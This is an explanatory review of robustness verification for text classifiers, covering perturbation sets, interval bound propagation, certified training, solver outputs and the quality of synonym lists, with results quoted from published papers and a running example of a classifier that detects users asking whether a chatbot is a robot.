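# Robustness verification of natural-language classifiers: what has been certified, and how it compares with computer vision

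## What a robustness certificate for a text classifier states

A text classifier sorts pieces of text into a fixed set of classes. It might label a film review positive or negative, or decide whether a message to a chatbot needs special handling. Most text classifiers are neural networks, and small changes of wording can flip their labels. Robustness verification tries to prove that no change within a stated range will flip the label, and such a proof is called a certificate. The field developed around image classifiers and was extended to text in 2019. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, described their work as the first to verify neural networks for language. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) published a closely related method the same year in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*.

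A 2018 California law prohibits bots from misleading people about their artificial identity in commercial dealings or to influence a vote. An operator might therefore put a small classifier in front of a chatbot to catch every form of "Are you a robot?", so that the chatbot can admit it is a machine. Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, collected over 2,500 ways of asking this question and a similar number of near misses, such as "do you like robots?". The strongest machine-learning classifier they trained, built on the language model BERT, labelled 95.5% of the test messages correctly. Its confident mistakes included "r u an machine" and "please tell me you are a person". On 370 new messages from crowd workers, its accuracy fell to 89.5%.

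A test score of this kind is an average over messages that somebody thought to collect. A user may type one that nobody did.

### From a sentence to a label

The computer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For example, "Are you a robot?" is split into five tokens. Each token is then converted to an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training so that words used in similar ways tend to have similar vectors. The simplest model of Jia and colleagues starts with 300 numbers per word, adjusts them, averages the vectors of all the words and feeds the average to a small neural network.

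Other systems embed the sentence as a whole. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, used Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into one vector, and gave their classifier 30 numbers per sentence. Those numbers go to 128 units, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU). Two output units combine the 128 results into two class scores, and the label is the class with the higher score. For example, if "asks about identity" scores 1.8 and "anything else" scores 0.3, the label is "asks about identity".

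This small classifier has about 4,000 parameters, compared with over 100 million in BERT, and the verifier examines only the small classifier. The proof therefore starts from a sentence's vector and does not cover whether Sentence-BERT placed the sentence sensibly in the vector space.

### The property

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to input x, and S(x) for the perturbation set, the collection of altered inputs that the certificate is to cover. The classifier is locally robust at x if

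f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

The certificate is local, meaning that it covers one input x and the inputs around it. Certifying a classifier on a thousand sentences therefore requires a thousand separate proofs.

For the chatbot, suppose that "are" may become "r", "you" may become "u", "a" may become "an", "robot" may become "bot", "chatbot" or "machine", and the question mark may disappear. S(x) then contains 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 64 sentences, including the original. One of them is "r u an machine". If BERT recognises the original question, this one sentence is enough to show that the property is false for BERT.

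Researchers define S(x) in several ways. Jia and colleagues give each word a list of allowed substitutes and let every word change at once. Huang and colleagues allow up to a fixed number of synonym swaps or typos. *CluCERT* (2025) defines S(x) as every sentence that differs from the original in at most d token positions. Taken literally, this last definition with d = 1 includes "are you a doctor?", which should receive a different label. A certificate over such a set would prove that the classifier mislabels at least one sentence in it. The proof does not check whether the sentences in S(x) should share a label, so a certificate's value depends on the choice of S(x) as much as on the proof.

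*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a certificate shows a prediction to be stable, not correct. If the classifier wrongly labels "please tell me you are a person" as "anything else", a certificate at that sentence guarantees the same error for all its variants. Papers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that the label stays the same throughout S(x).

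With 64 sentences, a proof only requires running the classifier on each, but the number of variants grows quickly. Huang and colleagues took the short sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." and allowed up to three typos, each replacing a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard, which gives 2,951 variants. For the film reviews in the IMDB dataset, the substitution lists of Jia and colleagues yield a median of 10³¹ variants per review. At a billion variants a second, checking them all for one such review would take about 300 trillion years.

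Verifiers reason about the set as a whole instead. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, write the problem as a search for the worst-case margin, the largest value that

(score of a wrong class) − (score of the right class)

takes anywhere in S(x). If that maximum is below zero for every wrong class, the classifier is robust at x. The exact maximum is usually too expensive, so many verifiers compute a number that is certain to be at least as large. Suppose a verifier shows that over all 64 sentences the score for "asks about identity" never drops below 0.9 and the score for "anything else" never exceeds 0.7. The margin is then at most −0.2, and the certificate holds. Suppose instead that the two bounds come out as 0.6 and 0.8. The margin might now reach +0.2, but it might not, since the sentence with the lowest right score need not be the one with the highest wrong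 score. The classifier may be perfectly robust and the verifier unable to show it.

### The answers a verifier can give

A verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample (an x′ in S(x) with a different label from x), or returns "unknown".

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if it can decide every case given enough time. The method with the two bounds above is sound but incomplete, so it can fail to certify a property that is true. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the running time of complete methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In practice, a complete verifier also returns "unknown" when it runs out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report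 that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, left 2,994 of 60,000 questions about image classifiers unresolved after 1,000 seconds on each.

The output of these tools invites misreading. The user of a solver does not write down the property but describes a counterexample. For the chatbot classifier, the description would give a lower and an upper bound for each of the 30 inputs and add that the score for "anything else" is at least the score for "asks about identity". Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the standard language for such queries, define the solver's task as deciding whether any input satisfies all the conditions together. Hence:

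| Solver output | Meaning | Verdict on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| SAT (satisfiable) | a counterexample exists | violated |
| UNSAT (unsatisfiable) | no counterexample exists | proved |
| unknown or timeout | neither shown | open |

SAT is the bad result, although it sounds like a good one. Plain words can be just as confusing. Casadio and colleagues use "true" in one passage to mean that a counterexample exists, and shortly afterwards to mean that verification succeeded.

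Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An UNSAT answer is harder to check, and the competition's rules account for this. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. One benchmark contains deliberately hidden counterexamples to expose tools that wrongly report UNSAT. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, can make this mistake because it infers the range of a network's outputs from sampled inputs. Its developer describes its UNSAT results as "high-confidence but unsound".

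Rounding is a subtler threat to soundness. Many solvers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network runs in finite-precision arithmetic, and Roy and colleagues note that a proof about the real-number function is not sound for the deployed network. Their standard now allows real-number reasoning only if the query's author explicitly permits it. The competition checks counterexamples on a fixed software version, and a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ cannot overturn another tool's proof. These details matter little when the two scores are far apart, but they can change the verification result when the scores differ only in the fifth decimal place.

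Certificates also differ in how certain they are. A deterministic certificate, such as those of Huang and of Jia, is calculated from the network's weights and does not depend on chance. A statistical certificate applies to a classifier that takes a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the input, and it may be wrong with a small probability that the user sets in advance. *SAFER* (2020) derives a certificate of this kind for all synonym substitutions in a text.

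### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

An attack is a program that searches S(x) for a variant that the classifier labels wrongly. Any such variant is a counterexample, but a failed search doesn't prove robustness, because the attack checks only a small part of the set. If a sound verifier certifies x, the classifier labels every variant in S(x) correctly. If it fails to certify x, the classifier may still be robust there. Running both on the same classifier and inputs therefore bounds the share of inputs on which it is robust. The share the verifier certifies is the lower bound, and the share on which the attack finds no counterexample is the upper bound.

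Take 100 film reviews, too long for anyone to test all their variants:

| What happened | Reviews |
|---|---|
| The classifier mislabels the original review | 10 |
| Right label, but the attack finds a variant that changes it | 20 |
| Right label, the attack fails, and the verifier has no proof | 15 |
| Right label, and the verifier proves it for every variant | 55 |

Ordinary accuracy is 90%. Accuracy under attack is 70%, because the classifier still labels 70 reviews correctly under attack, and certified accuracy is 55%. The true robust accuracy, the share of reviews that the classifier labels correctly in every variant, is therefore between 55% and 70%, and the 15 undecided reviews account for the gap. A better attack may lower the upper figure and a tighter verifier may raise the lower one, without any change to the classifier. This range is valid only if the attack and the verifier used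 the same S(x). An attack that swaps any number of words and a certificate for two swaps give bounds on different quantities.

The upper figure can greatly overstate robustness. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier for sentences from film reviews on adversarial examples, the variants that an attack had found. It kept the right label for 74.9% of the test sentences when they attacked it with typos, but for only 25.8% when they tried every permitted combination of typos. The attack had missed counterexamples for about half of the test set.

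The lower figure can also mislead, though in the safer direction, by understating robustness. Maleki and Adibi verified a network that recognises handwritten digits, for which attacks had shown that the true robust accuracy was at most 48%. A slow verifier alone certified 22% of the inputs. When they ran a faster verifier first and used the slow one only on the remaining inputs, the share rose to 36% for the same network, and the running time fell from 156 minutes to 72. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect a fragile classifier or a weak proof method, and only comparing it with the accuracy under attack helps to tell which.

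### The ε-ball

In image verification, S(x) is usually an ε-ball. An image is already a vector, with one number for each colour value of each pixel, and the ball contains all vectors x′ in which no number differs from its counterpart in x by more than ε:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }.

With this distance measure, the "ball" is a cube. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each and sets ε to 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Every pixel may shift by up to that much at the same time. Each point in the cube is an image that looks the same as the original to a person, so a single number, ε, defines a set of images that people can agree should keep the same label.

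Unlike pixel brightness, which can change gradually, replacing "robot" with "machine" jumps from one vector to another. Most of the vectors around and between them correspond to no sentence, a mismatch known as the embedding gap. Huang and colleagues point out that a box large enough to contain a single swap at any position also contains points at which every word has changed at once.

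## Which rewordings a certificate covers, and whether they keep the meaning

A researcher can define S(x) as a set of actual sentences, by stating which edits to the original are allowed, instead of as a region around a vector. The table shows the usual kinds of edit applied to the positive one-line review "The film is good, not bad."

| Allowed edit | A harmless member of the set | A member that needs another label |
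|---|---|---|
| Synonyms at every position | "The movie is nice, not poor." | depends on the synonym list |
| Synonyms for at most k words | "The movie is good, not bad." (k = 1) | depends on the synonym list |
| Deleting words | "Film is good, not bad." | "The film is bad." |
| Inserting words | "The film is very good, not bad." | "The film is not good, not bad." |
| Reordering words | "The film is not bad, good." | "The film is bad, not good." |
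| Changing characters | "The film is goood, not bad." | "The film is good, now bad." |
| Paraphrasing the sentence | "A good film rather than a bad one." | depends on who or what rewrites it |

### Replacing words

Jia and colleagues let every word be replaced at once, each by any word on its own list. *SAFER* adds a limit R on the number of words that may differ from the original, but its main experiments set R to the length of the text, so every word can still be replaced.

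If each word of a 20-word sentence has 8 substitutes, each position has 9 options, and the set contains 9²⁰ sentences, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. At a billion classifications a second, trying them all would take about 385 years. With 4 substitutes per word the total falls to 5²⁰, about 9.5 × 10¹³, which would take just over a day. A limit on the number of changed words helps far more. With at most three replacements and 8 substitutes per word, the count is

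1 + 20·8 + 190·8² + 1,140·8³ = 596,001,

where 20, 190 and 1,140 are the numbers of ways to choose one, two or three positions. A computer can simply check all of these, but not the 10²⁷¹ members of the largest set that Jia and colleagues obtain for an IMDB review.

### Deleting, inserting and reordering words

In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) formally define three further edits. Deletion removes the words at m′ chosen positions, and insertion adds m′ words at chosen positions. Reordering keeps all the words but moves the one at position i to position rᵢ. They argue that these edits, together with synonym replacement, cover almost all the changes that attacks make to text.

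The definitions don't restrict which words move, appear or disappear, so they allow inserting or deleting a "not", which can reverse the meaning of a review. For deletion, an unchanged label may be the wrong property to verify. According to Casadio and colleagues, Welbl and colleagues instead verified that a classifier does not become more confident as words are deleted from its input.

### Changing characters

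The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Write s′ for the string s without its first character. If s and t begin with the same character, then d(s, t) = d(s′, t′). Otherwise

d(s, t) = 1 + min{ d(s′, t), d(s, t′), d(s′, t′) },

where the three options correspond to a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. When one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other. A certificate of radius k covers every string within distance k of the original. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, "Are you a robot?" has 974 neighbours at distance 1.

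Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, give deterministic certificates for distances 1 and 2. They explain that interval bound propagation, the method behind most earlier deterministic certificates, assumes inputs of a fixed length. Those earlier certificates could therefore cover replacements but not insertions or deletions. For example, the keyboard typos of Huang and colleagues never change a sentence's length.

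Statistical certificates also cover edits that change the text's length. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies text classifiers for every combination of up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions. *RS-Del* (2023) lets a user restrict the set of edits to some of these operations, such as insertions and substitutions only.

Levenshtein distance measures differences in spelling, so a certificate based on it can exclude rewordings that keep the meaning and cover others that change it. A certificate of radius 2 covers replacing "robot" with "bot", which takes two deletions. It doesn't cover shortening "are you" to "r u", which takes four, although any reader would understand the result. It does cover changing "not" to "now", which takes one substitution and can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

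### Paraphrasing whole sentences

No formal rule determines whether one sentence is a paraphrase of another, so researchers use paraphrases produced by people or programs. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, to rephrase each sentence five times. They used these rewordings to mark out a region of vectors that should also contain unseen paraphrases, so the region depends on the choice of chatbot. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on word-level edits, partly because it is hard to rephrase a whole sentence without changing its meaning.

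### How a synonym list is made

In ordinary word vectors, "good" and "bad" often lie close together because people use them in similar contexts. Jia and colleagues therefore choose substitutes using counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to move antonyms apart. For each word, they take up to eight nearest neighbours within a maximum distance.

A language model, which estimates how probable a piece of text is, then filters the list of substitutes for each position. It compares the original and altered text, looking at the changed word and up to six words on either side. A substitute is removed if it lowers the log-probability by more than 5, which, with natural logarithms, means making the passage more than about 150 times less probable. The filter removes nonsense, but a fluent substitute with the wrong meaning can pass.

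Jia and colleagues compute all the replacement lists from the original sentence. An earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues changed one word at a time and looked up new neighbours after each change, so a word could drift from its original meaning over several steps. To see how far such chains reach, Jia and colleagues grouped every word with its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 fell into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words, nearly half the vocabulary, had no neighbours, so a certificate based on these lists covers no replacements for them.

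Words without substitutes can inflate a certified score, because no permitted change can affect a classifier that relies only on them. Jia and colleagues noticed this incentive to rely on such words and deleted all words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary from the reviews, but words in the vocabulary that have no substitutes remained.

*SAFER* builds its lists differently, admitting every word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that of the original word (vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1). With these lists, *SAFER* reports a certified accuracy of 79.74% on IMDB for the method of Jia and colleagues, who had reported 74.2% with their own lists. Other settings may have differed too, so the lists may not account for the whole gap of 5.5 percentage points. But the gap is much larger than the 1.4 points by which *SAFER* beats the older method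 on the same type of network, so a ranking of methods means little unless all of them use the same lists. A short list also makes a high score easier to reach, because adding a word can never raise the true robust accuracy of a given classifier.

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) finds that a large fraction of the word substitutes produced by four widely used methods are ungrammatical or change the meaning. Methods that take synonyms from the lexical database WordNet do not distinguish between a word's senses. Filters based on the similarity of word or sentence vectors do not reliably remove the bad substitutes, and the usual grammar checker misses most wrong verb forms.

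### Whether substitutions keep the label

Jia and colleagues give examples of rewordings that an attack found within their permitted sets. "Catch phrases" became "captures phrases", "creepy guy" became "terrifying buddy", and "the worst writing and directing" became "the toughest writing and directing". The first is bad English, but a reader would still recognise the complaint, so a certificate that covers such sentences is only stricter than necessary. "Toughest" is a more serious problem because it removes the complaint. The other sentences in a long review would still show that the writer disliked the film, but in a one-line review the correct label could change.

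Studies that asked people to judge substitutions have reached very different conclusions. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the attack TextFooler, judges scored altered sentences against their originals as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators labelled the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap. Their labels stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences, but for only 71% of those constructed to be vulnerable to a swap. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) examined four attack methods on BERT and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks it analysed did not preserve the meaning.

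Part of the disagreement comes from whether people judged single word swaps or whole sentences. Hauser and colleagues collected ratings of individual swaps and used them to calculate probabilities for whole attacks. Small error rates compound quickly in such a calculation. If each swap independently has a 90% chance of keeping the meaning, a sentence with 20 swaps has only a 12% chance. A judge who reads a whole sentence may overlook several small shifts or consider them unimportant. The studies also asked different questions, and the answers can differ because a sentence can lose some of its meaning but keep its sentiment.

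These percentages describe sentences chosen by attacks, which may keep the original meaning less often than the rest of the set. An attack selects the variants that change the classifier's answer, and these are likely to include any whose correct label has changed. A certificate requires the classifier to give every variant in the set the same label as the original. If the correct label of even one variant is different, a classifier that labels the original correctly has to mislabel that variant to be certified. Training for certified robustness then pushes the classifier towards this error.

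### A human check of edits and paraphrases

Casadio and colleagues tested the rewordings used in their own verification work. Two annotators each judged 290 pairs of original and altered sentences, 160 from the R-U-A-Robot collection of questions about a chatbot's identity and 130 from a collection of medical and non-medical queries. Simple rules produced some of the alterations, such as swapped letters or repeated words, and Vicuna produced the rest. The annotators could also answer "unsure", so the percentages below do not add up to 100.

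| Dataset and method | Pairs | Label unchanged (annotator 1 / 2) | Label changed (annotator 1 / 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot identity, rules | 110 | 88% / 85% | 1% / 5% |
| Chatbot identity, Vicuna | 50 | 78% / 70% | 20% / 24% |
| Medical, rules | 80 | 90% / 97.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 50 | 88% / 74% | 4% / 0% |

The paraphrases did worse than the rule-based edits, and clear label changes were concentrated in the identity questions. These questions differ only slightly from messages in the other class, so a small shift can put one in that class. If each paraphrase of an identity question keeps the label with the probability in the table, and errors are independent, all five paraphrases would keep it for only 17% to 29% of the questions.

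The annotators often disagreed about which sentences were faulty. Their intraclass correlation on the label was 0.29, where 1 means identical ratings and values near 0 mean almost no agreement beyond chance. A low value is more likely when most ratings are the same, because the statistic depends on a few exceptions, but those exceptions are the sentences a verifier would need to exclude. Casadio and colleagues also acknowledge that the label was ambiguous for some identity questions.

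One of the faulty paraphrases started from "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna changed this to "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about what the chatbot is. Another message was a question about whether a computer's ability to feel emotions "make[s] you a computer or an actual human". The altered version replaced "you" with "it", which made the question about machines in general. Both annotators rated this pair as highly similar in meaning but judged that the label had changed.

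The same edit can be safe for one task and unsafe for another. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" adds a negation to the original question but still asks about identity. For medical queries, Casadio and colleagues left negation out because it would turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee". They also note that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another, although both words are positive in a film review.

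Some paraphrases probably keep the label but don't resemble what people type. For example, Vicuna rewrote "Hair loss!" as "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!" and "Where did my period go??" as "I seem to have misplaced my period."

Casadio and colleagues also tried an automatic filter that keeps a rewording if its sentence vector has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the original's. With Sentence-BERT, the filter kept 92% of Vicuna's rewordings of medical queries, but in the human check the two annotators placed only 74% and 70% of the medical paraphrases in the upper half of the similarity scale. The share that passed also depends on the embedding model, and ranged from 67% to 82% across three models for paraphrased identity questions. The filter is easy to run and removes some bad sentences, but it relies on the kind of sentence vectors whose reliability is in doubt.

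### Whether word substitution is the right test

In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue that swaps of single words cover a narrow part of language and leave out things that matter to people, such as negation and sarcasm. A classifier that is robust around "the movie was good" will also handle "the film was nice", but this does not guarantee that it will handle "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion in different words. This objection would remain even if every synonym list were perfect.

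One proposal is to test a classifier on sentences generated by a linguistic rule. For example, a rule for negation fills in templates to produce sentences such as "It is false that this thriller movie is very good." The classifier is robust to the rule if its expected accuracy on the generated sentences is at most a small amount τ below its ordinary accuracy. The rule may change the correct label, as negation does, as long as the new label is known. This test covers a wider range of language, but it measures average accuracy instead of giving a guarantee for every sentence, so a classifier could pass and still misclassify many individual sentences.

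Their experiments compared ordinary networks with networks trained by interval bound propagation to be robust on small ε-balls. The ordinary networks classified about 90% of standard test sentences correctly. On template sentences with negation, the ordinary fully connected networks scored 40%, and robust training with two sizes of ball gave 39% and 42%. On mixed sentiment, robust training lowered their accuracy from 47% to below 30%. Convolutional networks, which process short runs of neighbouring words, scored 38% on negation with ordinary training, and 50% and 47% with robust training at the two ball sizes. Guessing between two labels gives 50%, so none of these networks had learned to handle negation. BERT, without robust training, scored 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and about 84% on sarcasm.

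These results show that making the networks robust to small shifts of word vectors did not make them handle negation correctly. They are weaker evidence against certificates for synonym lists, because the networks had only about 40,000 parameters and were trained with ε-balls rather than word lists. Some template labels are also debatable. For example, sentences like "This thriller movie is not very bad" are labeled positive, although many readers would call them lukewarm.

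Jia and colleagues had already described robustness to word substitution as a "necessary (but not sufficient)" property of a model that understands language. One of their ordinary classifiers correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but switched to positive when "found" became "discovered". That is a fault whatever else understanding requires. Readers can also inspect a synonym list, which they cannot do with "all paraphrases". Someone who objects to "toughest" as a substitute for "worst" can remove it and run the verifier again.

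This defence depends on the quality of the list. If "toughest" stays on it, a classifier may fail the test because it correctly distinguishes the two words, so robustness to the list is no longer a necessary property. A person could check a list by hand, since the 20-word sentence with 1.2 × 10¹⁹ variants has only 160 individual swaps, which would take a few minutes to read. This check would still miss swaps that are harmless alone but change the label when combined.

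## Deterministic certificates for word and character edits

A synonym list determines which sentences a certificate must cover. Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers all combinations of synonyms without running the classifier on each one, by replacing each value the network computes with a range that is certain to contain it. Researchers had already used IBP on image classifiers when Huang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues adapted it to text.

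### How interval bound propagation works

Suppose a review consists of the single word "good", which can be replaced only by "fine" or "nice", and each word's embedding has two coordinates, x and y. The classifier computes x + y − 0.8 and labels the review positive if the result is above zero.

| Word | Embedding (x, y) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.4 |
| fine | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.3 |
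| nice | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.1 |

All three scores are above zero, so the classifier is robust here. IBP tries to prove this as follows.

1. Draw a box around the embeddings. For each coordinate, take the lowest and the highest value among the permitted words. Here x runs from 0.6 to 1.0 and y from 0.1 to 0.5.
2. Pass the box through the affine layer, which multiplies its inputs by weights a and adds a constant b. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds of the inputs, the output has centre μ = a · (l + u)/2 + b and radius r = |a| · (u − l)/2, where |a| means the weights without their signs. It lies between μ − r and μ + r. Here μ = 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.3 and r = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the score lies between −0.1 and 0.7.
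3. If a ReLU follows, apply it to both ends of the range. This is enough because a ReLU never falls when its input rises. It would turn the range above into 0 to 0.7. Deeper networks repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer.
4. Compare the lowest possible score of the right label with the highest possible score of every other label. With a single score, as here, the lower end has to be above zero.

The lower end is −0.1, so IBP fails to prove the property even though it is true. The failure comes from the corner (0.6, 0.1), which combines the x of "fine" with the y of "nice" and does not correspond to any word.

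In a longer text, every position has its own box, and the amount of computation hardly depends on how many sentences the boxes contain. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews in 5 seconds, while their attack took over 3 hours on the same reviews. They also added a rule for networks that multiply two uncertain numbers, as recurrent and attention-based networks do. The smallest and largest possible products are always among the four products of the endpoints of the two numbers' ranges.

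The example becomes provable if one coordinate of the embedding is s = x + y. The three words then have s = 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9, so the box starts at 0.9 and the score cannot fall below 0.1. Jia and colleagues therefore put a trainable layer between the ready-made word vectors and the box, so that training can find coordinates in which synonyms fit tightly into boxes. With this layer, their convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 72.5% on the reviews they used for tuning, compared with at most 52.2% without it.

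Huang and colleagues pass every variant with a single swap through the first layer before taking the lowest and highest values, so they don't need the first box. In the example, this gives a range from 0.1 to 0.4, and the proof succeeds. To cover up to δ swaps, they multiply the shift that each single swap causes by δ. When δ is 2, a sentence with two swaps lies halfway between two of these stretched points, so bounds that hold for the points also hold for the sentence. The bounds can be loose because they allow for the most harmful swap happening δ times, which may be impossible in any real sentence.

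### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

IBP proves almost nothing about an ordinary network. Jia and colleagues certified 0.1% of reviews for a convolutional network that they had trained in the usual way. Their certified training changes the network to suit the verifier by minimising

(1 − κ) · (ordinary loss) + κ · (worst-case loss).

The loss measures how badly the network fits the correct labels. The worst-case loss is IBP's upper bound on the loss over all permitted combinations of substitutes, and κ sets its weight, up to 0.8 for film reviews. The bound is computed from the network's weights by simple arithmetic, so the usual training algorithm can lower it directly. Training starts with each box shrunk to a point and gradually expands it to full size. When training used full-size boxes from the start, certified accuracy was 5 points lower for the convolutional network and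 22 points lower for the model that averages word vectors.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 IMDB reviews and on the 9,824 test pairs of SNLI. For each SNLI pair, the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and only the second sentence could change. One of the networks, an LSTM, reads the text one word at a time and updates a vector called its state. The table gives accuracy under attack, then certified accuracy.

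| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged word vectors | 9.6% / 0.8% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9% / 0.1% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | 40.5% / 2.3% | 75.0% / 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention between the sentences | 40.3% / 1.4% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

After certified training, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by only about two points, and the true robust accuracy lies between them. Adding four random variants of each review to the training data helped much less. The convolutional network then scored 35.2% under attack and 0.3% certified, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between those figures.

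Attacks on the certified network also either succeeded by changing a couple of words or did not succeed, whereas attacks on ordinary networks could also succeed through the combined effect of many small changes. Most of the certified network's failures were on reviews it had classified with low confidence before the attack. It had given the correct label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of its failures, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

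Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered text, known as clean accuracy. It fell from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB, and from 83% to 79% for the simpler SNLI model. The certified IMDB network reached only 86% on the reviews it was trained on, less than the ordinary network achieved on new ones. Making it deeper or wider did not help.

Part of this drop in accuracy comes from the proof method. The worst-case loss penalises a low score at the empty corner (0.6, 0.1) just as it would penalise a misclassified word, so training sacrifices accuracy to raise scores at points that no text can reach. A tighter verifier would reduce this part of the drop. Another part would remain even with a perfect verifier, because the network has to ignore informative differences between permitted substitutes, such as "worst" and "toughest".

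### When certified training is worth its cost

Huang and colleagues limited the number of swaps so that they could check their results exactly by trying every variant. They used shallow convolutional networks on two datasets, sentences from film reviews (SST) and news articles sorted by topic (AG News). They compared certified training with adversarial training, which adds the variants found by an attack to the training data.

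| Task and training | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Correct on every variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 typos, adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, 3 typos, certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, 3 synonyms, adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, 3 synonyms, certified | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, 2 typos, adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| AG News, 2 typos, certified | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

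Certified training nearly triples the true robust accuracy against typos in film reviews, but against synonym substitutions it adds 1.9 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.3 points. The synonym sets are much smaller, with at most 5,136 variants per sentence compared with 1.4 million for typos. A computer can quickly run a small classifier on 5,136 variants, which yields a certificate for any network, however it was trained. When so few changes are permitted, adversarial training followed by an exhaustive check may therefore be the better choice. IBP becomes valuable when the set is too large to enumerate.

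Huang and colleagues also increased the share of examples that IBP could verify by up to 33.2%, even for ordinary networks, by switching to counter-fitted word vectors, which bring synonyms closer together. In 2023 Wang and colleagues introduced EIBC, a training loss that pulls the vectors of synonyms together and so shrinks their boxes.

Bounds of this kind can also prove the deletion property of Welbl and colleagues (2020), that a model does not become more confident when words are deleted. A verifier can compute an upper bound on the model's confidence over all the shortened texts and check that this bound is no higher than the confidence on the full text.

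*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) combined adversarial examples with interval bounds, but the method could not handle recurrent networks such as LSTMs because its interval step required an affine first layer. The same group's next method, ARC (Abstractive Recursive Certification, 2021), was built for LSTMs. Many variants of a sentence begin with the same words, and ARC stores the network's state after each shared beginning instead of computing it again (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, 2023). For example, if only "robot" may change in "Are you a robot?", the LSTM processes "Are you a" once for all the variants. Bouri and Saoud report in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) that ARC is effective for up to two word substitutions and degrades significantly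 beyond that.

### Inserting and deleting characters

Boxes fail for arbitrary typos even when the length of the text stays fixed. If any character may replace any other, the box at each position must contain the whole alphabet, so together the boxes contain every text of that length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore use no boxes in their method, LipsLev, and instead bound how much a single edit can change the scores.

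Let g be the margin, the score of the right label minus the score of a wrong one. Suppose that k edits can never change g by more than G · k. The number G is called a Lipschitz constant, and the label is safe for

k = ⌊g / G⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With g = 2.5 and G = 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.5, while a third might change the label. Computing the certificate takes one run of the classifier, whatever the length of the text.

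To find G, LipsLev multiplies the largest effect that each part of a convolutional network can have:

G = ‖w − w′‖ · M(K₁) · … · M(Kₗ) · M(E).

M(E) is the largest change that one edit can make to the embeddings. For an insertion or deletion, this is the length of the longest character vector, and for a replacement, it is the largest distance between two character vectors. Each output of a convolutional layer depends on a window of several positions, so one changed character affects several outputs, and M(K) adds up the filter's strength over the window. The vectors w and w′ are the final-layer weights for the two classes. The proof uses the ERP distance, a version of Levenshtein distance for sequences of vectors, to measure changes between the layers.

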